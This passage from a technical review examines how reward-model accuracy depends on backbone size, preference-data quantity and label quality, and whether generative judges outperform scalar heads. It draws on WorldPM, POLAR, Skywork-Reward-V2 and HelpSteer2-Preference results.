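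Noisy labels are another possibility. Wang and colleagues show examples in which chatbot users chose an incorrect proof or code that could not work. But the WorldPM models seem to have scored well below the highest accuracy that such noise allows. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, and a later 8B scalar model matched 77.3%. This comparison would be less convincing if the later model's training data, from more than 40 public sources, included some of the same votes.

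A mismatch between what forum voters and chatbot users prefer fits the evidence better. StackExchange users vote on answers to technical questions and often know the subject, while many chatbot prompts have no expert answer. If this mismatch is the main cause, a larger backbone should help once the training data contain preferences like those of chatbot users.

### The same fine-tuning data at 7B and 72B

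*WorldPM* includes results that test this prediction. The team fine-tuned 7B and 72B Qwen2.5 backbones, without the forum training, on three public preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). The table gives unweighted averages of the published accuracies, without style control. In each cell, the first number is for 7B and the second for 72B.

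| Tests | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (eight tests) | 65.1 → 69.3 | 65.8 → 71.4 | 71.1 → 77.5 |
| Adversarial (three tests) | 59.4 → 74.4 | 64.0 → 77.0 | 65.5 → 78.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1 → 62.2 | 60.9 → 62.1 | 65.5 → 67.6 |
| Safety (four tests) | 84.4 → 87.9 | 87.6 → 88.0 | 84.9 → 82.9 |

The 72B backbone is about ten times as large, which is 3.4 doublings. On the objective tests it adds 4.3 to 6.4 points, or 1.3 to 1.9 points per doubling, close to the figure for summaries in 2020. On the users' votes it adds 0.2 to 2.1 points in total. The smallest of these three gains is within sampling error, but the other two are probably real. A larger backbone therefore helps to predict users' votes, but much less than it helps to find correct answers.

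The adversarial tests show the largest gains, at 13 to 15 points. Most of that seems to come from the larger models being less biased toward length and formatting. When the team added the style features to the regression, the 7B models improved so much that the advantage of the 72B models shrank to about 4 points. The regression learns from the test's own labels how style relates to the correct answer, so a developer could not expect these adjusted accuracies in use. They do suggest that the 7B models had much of the necessary information about content but gave too much weight to appearance.

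Safety scores have no consistent trend with model size. When trained on RLHFlow, the larger model scores two points lower on average, mainly because its score on RM-Bench's refusal test falls from 95.8 to 88.7. Training data matters as much as size in this experiment, since the 7B model trained on RLHFlow nearly matches the 72B model trained on UltraFeedback on the objective tests.

Larger backbones also gained more from the forum data, mainly when fine-tuning data were scarce. On PPE's five correctness tests, training on the forum data before fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 added 1.6 points at 7B and 4.9 points at 72B. With the much larger RLHFlow dataset in place of HelpSteer2, it added 1.4 points at 7B and 1.6 points at 72B.

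### A power law for a different task

The exponent of −0.0425 used earlier comes from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy. This needs no human labels because the developers know which language model wrote each response.

Each training example has one prompt and three responses. Policy A wrote responses A1 and A2, and policy B wrote B1. The reward model receives the prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and returns a single score. With A1 as the reference, training pushes the score of A2 above that of B1 by minimising

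loss = −ln σ(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1)),

where σ is the logistic function and both scores also depend on the prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "written by the same policy" in place of "preferred by a labeller". A shorter second stage brings in human judgement. Annotators rank three responses, the best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

To study scale, Dou and colleagues trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. For the number of parameters N, they fitted

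L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425),

with an R² of 0.9886, which means that the curve accounts for almost 99% of the variation in loss among the five models. For training compute C, they fitted L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342), with an R² of 0.9912. If N counts individual parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion. Random guessing would give 0.69.

Larger models did better at this task over the range tested, but the close fit is weak evidence for the exact form of the trend. A curve that falls by a constant amount with each doubling of model size would differ from the power law by less than 0.001 at every point in that range. Five models are also too few to establish whether the loss eventually reaches a floor. The released POLAR models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, are both outside the fitted range.

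A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on a preference benchmark, because a model can identify the author of a response from its vocabulary, formatting or usual length, and none of these shows which response is better. If the formula held at larger sizes, the 7B model's loss would be about 6% lower than the 1.8B model's. Yet Dou and colleagues report that the two performed similarly on preference tests after fine-tuning, scoring 81.0% and 79.7% on science and technology questions, for instance. Models that skipped the first stage were also competitive on these tests, although the full method and the larger size both produced better policies in reinforcement learning.

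The accuracy figures for POLAR also come from an unusual task, in which the model is given the top-ranked response as a reference and must choose between the second- and third-ranked ones. On this task, the 7B POLAR model scored 5.8 points higher on average than a fine-tuned 72B WorldPM model. Dou and colleagues tested the older reward models with and without the reference and kept the better result, but those models had not been trained to use one. The comparison shows how well POLAR performs with a good example to follow, but not how much backbone size matters.

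### One recipe from 0.6B to 8B

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison across small backbones. Its seven scalar models were all trained on the same 26 million curated preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Four have Qwen3 backbones and three have Llama backbones. The average in the table covers RewardBench, RMB and the five benchmarks shown.

| Backbone | Average of seven | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
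|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

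Within the Qwen3 family, the average rises at every step, but the gain per doubling shrinks from about 2.9 points between 0.6B and 1.7B to 2.1 points between 1.7B and 4B and 1.5 points between 4B and 8B. Accuracy on users' votes (the PPE Preference column) also rises at every step. This supports the view that the flat subjective curves in *WorldPM* were due more to forum data than to any general limit on learning subjective preferences.

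JudgeBench is the exception, where accuracy falls 3.4 points from the 1.7B backbone to the 4B one. The benchmark is small enough that chance could explain the drop.

The Llama models do not follow the same pattern. Moving from 3B to 8B adds 8.7 points, and the 8B Llama model scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model of about the same size, a difference that parameter count cannot explain. The 3B and 8B Llama backbones come from different releases, so they differ in original training as well as size. Liu and colleagues also ran trials of their data on Llama-3.1-8B, so their recipe may suit that backbone especially well. The Qwen3 series is therefore the better guide to the effect of size.

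The gain from a larger backbone also varies widely between skills. On RewardBench 2, the 8B Qwen3 model averages 16.9 points higher than the 0.6B model. The score on Ties, the small domain of questions with several right answers, rises from 34.0 to 72.9, which accounts for 6.5 of the 16.9 points. Factuality rises by 21.6 points, but Math rises by only 5.4. A developer who wants a reward model for mathematics would therefore gain much less from the larger backbone than the average suggests.

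On RM-Bench, too, larger models are less easily misled by style. The better response is presented more elaborately in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the worse response is in its hard pairs. Between 0.6B and 8B, accuracy rises from 54.8% to 70.1% on the hard pairs but only from 90.3% to 91.9% on the easy pairs. Almost all the benefit of size on this benchmark comes from pairs where preferring the more elaborate response would give the wrong answer or would not help.

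### Size on mixed leaderboards

Published models also differ in backbone and data, so a leaderboard can give the wrong impression of the effect of size. Liu and colleagues list older reward models on the same seven benchmarks. InternLM2-20B-Reward averages 67.1, the same as OffsetBias and slightly less than ArmoRM, both of which have 8 billion parameters. Skywork's earlier 27B model averages 71.2, and Nemotron, with 70 billion parameters, averages 71.6.

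The 1.7B model in the newer Skywork series averages 75.2, ahead of every older scalar model in the comparison, including INF-ORM, a 70B model that averages 73.8. But INF-ORM leads by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2, so the smaller model's advantage depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

Reward models built on the same backbone can differ widely in accuracy. Skywork's earlier model on Llama-3.1-8B averages 69.1, and its new one on the same backbone averages 85.8. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to more and better-curated data. This 16.7-point gap is about twice the gain from going from 0.6B to 8B in the Qwen3 series. A small backbone with good data can therefore outscore a much larger one, though the same data would normally produce a still better model on a larger backbone.

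### Larger judges without preference training

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge by giving it written instructions instead of training it on preference pairs. Zhou and Li tested whether size helps such judges on RMGAP, their benchmark of style preferences. Qwen3-235B got 69.77% of the pairwise comparisons right when it ranked all four responses together. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of the scalar models, got 69.97%. Specialised training thus made up for a nearly thirtyfold difference in parameters.

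That ratio overstates the difference in computation, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token. The judge still has to process all four responses and generate a ranking, while the scalar model only outputs four scores.

The larger judge was more accurate when the instructions stayed the same. When the judges ranked the four responses together, Qwen3-8B scored 57.84%, 11.9 points below the 235B model. When they rated one response at a time from 1 to 10, the 8B model scored 44.95% and the 235B model 58.08%. Part of this second gap may come from the larger model giving fewer ties, which count as failures on RMGAP. The larger model also belongs to a later release, so its training differed as well as its size.

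The scoring method mattered about as much as the number of parameters. Zhou and Li also asked Qwen3-8B whether each response was good and used the probability of the answer "YES" as the score. With this method, the 8B model reached 67.13%, only 2.6 points below the 235B model's best result. DeepSeek-V3.2 has almost three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B and had helped to filter the benchmark's items. It still scored below Qwen3-235B's best result, reaching 67.83% when it ranked the responses together.

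The judges' main weakness was inconsistency rather than inaccuracy. RMGAP has three wordings of every prompt, and Zhou and Li checked how often a model ranked the four responses in exactly the same order under all three. The 8B scalar model did so in 57.95% of cases and Qwen3-235B in only 16.34%. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time, so Qwen3-235B was far from random, but rewording a prompt usually changed some part of its ranking.

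Position bias may explain some of this inconsistency, because Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before the judge ranked them. Rating one response at a time avoids that bias and raised Qwen3-235B's consistency to 40.01%, but lowered its pairwise accuracy by 11.7 points. Zhou and Li found that larger judges were not more consistent under this method.

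## How much do more and better preference data improve accuracy?

More preference data improves a reward model when most of the labels are correct and the prompts resemble those it will be used on. Otherwise, even millions of extra pairs may barely help. In experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, adding pairs with their original labels raised the average benchmark score by about 2 points. Training on largely the same pairs with corrected labels gave a score about 11 points higher.

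Developers can expand or improve preference data by adding more pairs of the kind they already have, adding new kinds of prompts, correcting wrong labels, or asking labellers for more information about each pair, such as how much better the preferred response is. Public datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference affected accuracy.

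### More pairs from the same source

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with backbones of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. The full datasets ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, the LMSYS dataset contains Chatbot Arena votes, and SafeRLHF covers safety.

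Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset generally rose with the amount of training data, but often only slightly. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the backbone. Reaching 95% of the full-dataset accuracy took at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF. The 7B models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

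Training on more preference pairs from the same dataset often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results on Chat, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and SafeRLHF on Safety, whatever the sample size. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Held-out accuracy can rise while benchmark accuracy falls because held-out pairs share patterns with the training data that the benchmark may lack. Suppose the longer response is preferred in 65% of a dataset's pairs but only 40% of a benchmark's. A model picks the longer response in 20% of pairs and judges the rest by content, with 60% accuracy. It gets 61% of the held-out pairs and 56% of the benchmark pairs right. If more training leads it to pick by length in 40% of pairs, held-out accuracy rises to 62% and benchmark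 accuracy falls to 52%.

Shen and colleagues did not test whether length or some other habit caused the declines they saw. Some declines may also be noise, since most of their models scored too low on Chat Hard and Reasoning for useful comparisons.

Newer results show a similar pattern. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. Two of the datasets are collections of Chatbot Arena votes, with about 55,000 and 100,000 conversations. The model trained on the larger collection scored 2.3 points higher on PPE Preference, which also uses Arena votes, but 3.7 points lower on PPE Correctness and 0.8 points lower on average over seven benchmarks. The larger collection therefore did not produce a better general-purpose reward model, but the collections differ in more than size, so the extra votes may not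 have caused the losses.

More pairs from one source can also improve accuracy elsewhere, as the 72B WorldPM model's gains on objective tests showed.

### More kinds of prompts

To measure the effect of prompt variety alone, researchers would have to fix the number of pairs, for example by comparing 300 pairs from each of 1,000 prompts with one pair from each of 300,000 prompts. Comparisons between whole datasets are weaker evidence, but some in the Skywork results are informative.

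Two of the datasets, both from the RLHFlow project, appear to differ mainly in about 2,000 safety pairs added to a base of 78,000. The model trained with the safety pairs averaged 68.9, compared with 66.2 for the model trained without them. It scored 9.1 points higher on RM-Bench, 5.7 on RewardBench, 3.4 on RMB and 3.0 on RewardBench 2, all of which test safety. It scored 0.8 points lower on PPE Correctness and 2.1 lower on JudgeBench, neither of which tests safety. If the datasets are otherwise the same, the small addition helped mainly because it covered a kind of prompt missing from the base.

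A large but narrow dataset can be less useful than its size suggests. A model trained on AceCodePair-300K, a collection of coding pairs, averaged 65.0. A model trained on HelpSteer2, which has only about 7,000 general-purpose pairs, averaged 63.6 but predicted users' votes better (61.5 versus 56.6).

Combining datasets does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on all the datasets together, it averaged 68.9, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4. The half-point difference could be chance, but the combined model did not score higher despite having far more pairs and more varied prompts. Conflicting labels are one possible reason. In early trials, the team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial cues such as text format, but they did not study this systematically.

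### How the Skywork team curated 40 million pairs

The Skywork team started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs have prompts or responses written by language models. Information requests and coding make up more than 70% of the collection. The team removed duplicates and any pair that shared a sequence of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt.

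Curation began with about 80,000 seed pairs, the dataset behind the team's earlier reward models. The first stage then expanded the collection to roughly a million pairs over eight rounds, each with the following steps:

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and which qualities the user wants. They also write a short guideline for judging that pair.
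2. Human annotators check some of the pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. The results are called gold labels.
3. The team trains a scalar reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the gold pairs.
4. A search finds unverified pairs similar to the gold pairs that the model handled badly. It retrieves up to eight for each gold pair that the model ranked wrongly. If the model gave the right response a probability p above 0.5, the limit is 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 0.6 and one at 0.9.
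5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. Each model judges a pair repeatedly, and the team combines the verdicts.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The team trained another reward model, the "gold" model, only on human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. The language models judged only the pairs where the best first-stage model disagreed with the original label.

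The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. In sample checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. About one in seven of the kept labels therefore still conflicted with a human judgement, although some of these pairs may have no clear winner.

Fewer than 20 human annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, nine months would yield only about 80,000 to 120,000, at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $80,000.

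### Separating quantity from quality

Skywork's most useful data experiments use an early version of the collection that has 16 million pairs. After each round of the first stage, the team trained reward models on the pairs collected so far, treating the labels in several ways. The table shows the models' average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
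|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Over eight rounds, adding more pairs with their original labels raised the score by 2.2 points. Human-guided filtering left fewer pairs, but the final score was 6.8 points higher. In this comparison, data quality therefore mattered more than quantity.

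Reversing the labels judged to be wrong adds another 4 points. This restores pairs that filtering had removed, so the corrected and unfiltered versions contain largely the same pairs. The 10.8-point gap between them is the best available estimate of the accuracy gained from better labels on this collection. The two versions are not perfectly matched, because the corrected one leaves out pairs on which the human and automatic labels disagreed.

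The benefit of more data also depended on the labels. The score rose by 10 points over the eight rounds with corrected labels, but with the original labels, the model trained on another 12 million pairs in the second stage scored no higher than the one trained on the seed data alone.

Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human guidance, gained only 2.0 of the 6.8 points. Reversing labels in this version added just 0.3 points. The team did not take this version into the second stage, and the newest language models might label pairs better than the ones the team used.

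Smaller, single-round trials support the same conclusion. Filtering with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the models' instructions raised it by a further 0.9 points. Human curation gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the seed model.

The procedure for human annotators also affected accuracy. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the seed model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the descriptions from step 1, and 3.2 points when they used search engines and the rest of the protocol. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points before the trial. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is probably real.

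Differences in how often each method matched the gold labels help to explain these results. On questions with an objective answer, language models alone matched 75% of the labels, people without language-model tools matched 81%, and language models given retrieved human examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84% respectively. The annotators who produced the gold labels had access to language models, so this test may favour methods that combine human and language-model judgements.

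A relatively small amount of curated data can produce a strong model. Partway through a training run, after 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the 16 million), an 8B model had outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. Those pairs had already passed a selection process that drew on a much larger pool, so a developer who simply collected 290,000 public pairs could not expect the same result.

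### Old and new data on the same backbone

The gap between the team's old and new reward models on Llama-3.1-8B (v0.2 and V2 in the table) varies widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | v0.2, about 80,000 pairs | V2, 26 million pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 3.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 12.3 |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 15.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 20.9 |
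| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 19.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 28.1 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 17.1 |
| Average | 69.1 | 85.8 | 16.7 |

Scores on RewardBench, which were already close to the maximum, improve very little. The largest gain is on RM-Bench. Its hard pairs are those in which style favours the worse response, and accuracy on them rises from 49.3% to 86.5%. Training on the new data seems to have made the model give style much less weight.

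The 16.7-point average gain combines the effects of more data and better data. The new dataset is about 325 times as large, or a little over eight doublings, so the gain would be about 2 points per doubling if size alone explained it. The results with the original labels make that explanation unlikely. Training settings also changed, including a much larger batch size, but Liu and colleagues report that the larger batches did not affect final performance.

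If this comparison used the new Qwen3-8B model instead of the new Llama model, the average gain would appear to be only 10.2 points. The gain from the new data may also vary by backbone. A Gemma-2-2B model trained on the new data averages 74.0, about 8 points more than another team's reward model on the same backbone, though the teams' training methods may also have differed.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels in the discarded pool and added these pairs to the 26 million. The resulting 8B model averaged 88.6, 2.8 points more. They caution that they did not check the reversed labels closely and that some discarded pairs may have been labeled correctly in the first place.

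### Random errors and shared errors

Reward models can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose labellers would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and an experimenter then flips 30% of all labels at random. The share of labels that favour A falls to

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

If 30% of preference labels are flipped at random, the response that most annotators prefer still gets the majority of labels, so a reward model with enough data can learn the correct ranking. Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by 1 − 2f, which is 0.4 here. The number of pairs required grows with the inverse square of that factor, so a developer needs at least six times as many pairs to learn the same ranking equally reliably.

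When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, their models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had with the original labels. They call the datasets extremely noise invariant, but this measure understates the loss because guessing already scores 50%. A model that scored 70% with the original labels would score 66.5% if it kept 95% of its accuracy, but only about 55% if it kept 79%. The 79% figure was for HH-RLHF with a Llama 2 7B backbone. On UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, models kept at least 92% with every backbone.

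The flipped labels also made the models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50%. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a stronger reward model. It scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained with clean labels and 75.7% when half the labels were replaced at random. About half of the random replacements should still favour the correct response, so roughly a quarter of all labels favoured the wrong one. The model kept 90% of its original accuracy, in line with the 2024 results, but lost a quarter of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. Shifting the labels systematically did much less damage, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%, perhaps because shifted ratings mostly keep their order.

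Labelling errors in real datasets are often not random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is widespread in public preference data, whatever the source of the labels, and that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. It also warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong patterns. Extra preference pairs average out random mistakes, but they reinforce mistakes that most labellers share.

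Labels from a language model can contain shared errors of this kind. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model's preferences often differed from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, and also from preferences derived from average human ratings in the older HelpSteer dataset. They differed less on pairs about code, where a missing feature or syntax error is easier to spot. These differences can help find suspicious pairs, but they do not prove that the original labels are wrong, since the reward model also makes errors.

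Reward models may learn the preferences of the AI that labelled their training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared its best model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. The models were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labelled by humans, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 had also labelled part of the Skywork model's training data. The pattern is consistent with the model having learned GPT-4's preferences, though these subsets are small.

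In a simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made between 10% and 80% of the preference pairs ambiguous, meaning that each response had a 40 to 60% chance of winning. The reward models led to worse choices as the ambiguous share grew. Each dataset stayed the same size, so ambiguous pairs replaced clear ones. The simulation therefore supports collecting clearer pairs, but it does not show that removing ambiguous pairs from an existing dataset, a common precaution, would help.

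Training repeatedly on the same pairs could make memorisation worse. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after one pass when pairs from the same prompt were shuffled. WorldPM and Skywork-Reward-V2 both used a single pass and did not test more, so their results do not show how far repetition could replace new data.

### Ratings, preferences and written reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a comparison of label types because its annotators labelled the same responses in several ways. They rated each response from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness, then said which of two responses was better, whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

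Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preference judgements for each pair, then excluded the 10% of pairs with widely differing judgements and the 22% whose average rounded to no preference. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, partly because choosing the most similar judgements always increases agreement. The final training set had 6,766 pairs.

Using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the backbone, the team trained one model to predict helpfulness ratings and others to predict preferences. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner. To include the strength of the preference, they introduced a scaled version:

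loss = −m × ln P(winner preferred to loser),

where m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. At the same score difference, a "much better" pair therefore has three times the effect of a "slightly better" one.

| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

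Ratings and preferences gave almost the same accuracy once the preferences included strength. The 0.3-point difference is well within sampling error, about half a point for each model. Adding strength to ordinary preferences raised accuracy by 1.2 points, which is more likely to be a real gain. But a different way of using strength, which requires a larger score difference for stronger preferences, didn't improve accuracy when the model started from the same backbone.

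The combined model was the most accurate of the four, but its lead over ratings alone is also small enough to be due to chance. A real improvement is plausible, because preferences contain some information that the ratings miss. Preference has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

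The written justifications did not improve accuracy. Models trained to compare both responses and write only a verdict scored 90.0, while those also trained to write the justification scored 88.1. Wang and colleagues note that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed form, so more data or more structured justifications might give a different result.

All these scores come from the first RewardBench, where strong models already had similar scores. The experiment shows that several label types can work well on the same responses, but a harder benchmark might have revealed larger differences between them.

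### More data or a larger backbone?

No published study establishes a general rule for how much more preference data would improve accuracy as much as a given increase in model size. Such a study would train several backbones on different amounts of the same data, with more than one level of label quality, and test them all on current benchmarks. It would also need to include the costs of labelling, training and use.

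Some experiments vary data and model size together. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, doubling model size improved accuracy somewhat more than doubling the data, but the work covered only one task and used older models. Shen and colleagues used three model sizes and found that larger models gained less from additional data.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that larger models and more data both improved the ranking of responses on PRISM, a dataset of individual users' preferences. The differences between model sizes shrank as the dataset grew, so a small model with enough data might come close to a larger one. The result may not apply to an ordinary reward model, because the method builds personalised rewards from shared components.

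The *WorldPM* fine-tuning results do not show the same convergence. The 72B model's advantage over the 7B model on objective tests was smallest on HelpSteer2 and largest on RLHFlow, which has about 100 times as many pairs. Those datasets also differ in content and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used Qwen3 backbones with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70B gold reward model. They found that the quality of the selected responses, as scored by the gold model, grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but they did not measure accuracy on preference benchmarks.

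For developers starting with public preference data, the evidence favours checking the labels before moving to a larger backbone. In the Skywork experiments, better labels raised average benchmark scores by 10.8 points on largely the same pairs, while going from a 0.6B to an 8B Qwen3 backbone raised them by 8.4 points on the final dataset. These figures come from different experiments and benchmark averages, so the difference between them means little. A larger backbone also needs more compute for every response the reward model scores, whereas the labels only have to be improved once.

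If a reward model does badly on one kind of prompt, such as safety questions, a few thousand preference pairs of that kind may be the cheapest fix. If the labels are already good and new pairs bring little improvement, a larger backbone is the better choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could stop adding data once another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than about 0.3 points.

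## Do generative judges beat scalar heads trained on the same data and backbone?

Generative judges and scalar models with the same backbone and preference data score about equally on test pairs that resemble their training data. Judges often do better on pairs that don't, but most of the large gaps are for judges that generate reasoning before their verdict. For judges that output only a verdict, the best available estimate is a lead of four to five points on one benchmark.

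### How an answer-only judge learns

An answer-only judge learns to predict the correct verdict as the last token, after the instruction, the prompt and both responses. This is next-token prediction, the same method that trains language models to write.

For a prompt x with winner w and loser l, the two designs minimise these losses:

scalar loss = −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

judge loss = −ln P(v | x, A, B)

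Here σ is the logistic function and v is the token that names the winner. The losses are more alike than they look. The output layer first gives every token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. If "A" and "B" take almost all of the probability, their logits z_A and z_B give

P("A") = σ(z_A − z_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits in place of rewards. The judge prefers A whenever this probability is above one half.

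A scalar model's reward head usually starts with random weights, while a judge uses the output layer's weights for "A" and "B", which pretraining has already set. A judge also processes both responses together, so it can compare them in detail, for example at the line where two solutions to a problem diverge.

Processing both responses together takes little extra computation for a single pair. With a 200-token prompt, two 400-token responses and a 150-token instruction, the judge processes 1,150 tokens. The scalar model processes 1,200 because it reads the prompt once with each response. Correcting for position bias requires a second pass with the responses swapped. If a judge gives response A a 0.69 probability of being better when it appears first and 0.45 when it appears second, averaging the two gives 0.57 and removes the dependence on order.

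The pretrained output layer does not judge well without further training. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for direct verdicts before training it on preference data. Its verdicts matched 52.25% of the labels in UltraFeedback, barely better than guessing, and 60.60% of those in RewardBench.

### The first matched experiments

Mahan and colleagues then used this backbone and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs to train a scalar model, an answer-only judge and PairRM. PairRM processes both responses together, like a judge, but outputs a comparison score instead of a word.

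All three models scored about 73 to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On the unfamiliar RewardBench, the answer-only judge scored 78.9%. It beat the other two models on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, while PairRM had the best Safety score, at 81.8%.

The abstract reports a lead over scalar models of 10 to 45% on unfamiliar tests, but that figure is for a reasoning judge. The percentages also appear to be relative gains, not percentage points. The abstract reports that the same judge beat an untrained one by 9 to 31% on familiar data, where the accuracies were 73.9% against 67.75% and 90.2% against 68.8%. Those accuracies give leads of 9% and 31% only when compared as ratios.

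The reasoning judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. If the 10% refers to this test, the scalar model scored about 74.5%, four to five points below the answer-only judge. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large on almost 3,000 pairs. Voting is also unlikely to explain it. The team took a majority vote over 32 samples for their generative models, but for an answer-only judge, such a vote nearly always returns the more probable token, which a single pass already identifies.

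PairRM also processes both responses together, yet it trailed the judge on three of the four sections, which suggests that joint processing does not fully explain the judge's advantage. The pretrained output layer may help a judge apply what it has learned to new kinds of prompts.

The team repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. All three models scored about 94% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, the answer-only judge scored 70.8% and the scalar model scored below 50%. Below-chance accuracy means the scalar model had learned a pattern that favours the wrong response there, so the gap of more than 20 points may be specific to these two datasets. The judge also scored below the untrained backbone, which reached 76.6% when asked to reason first.

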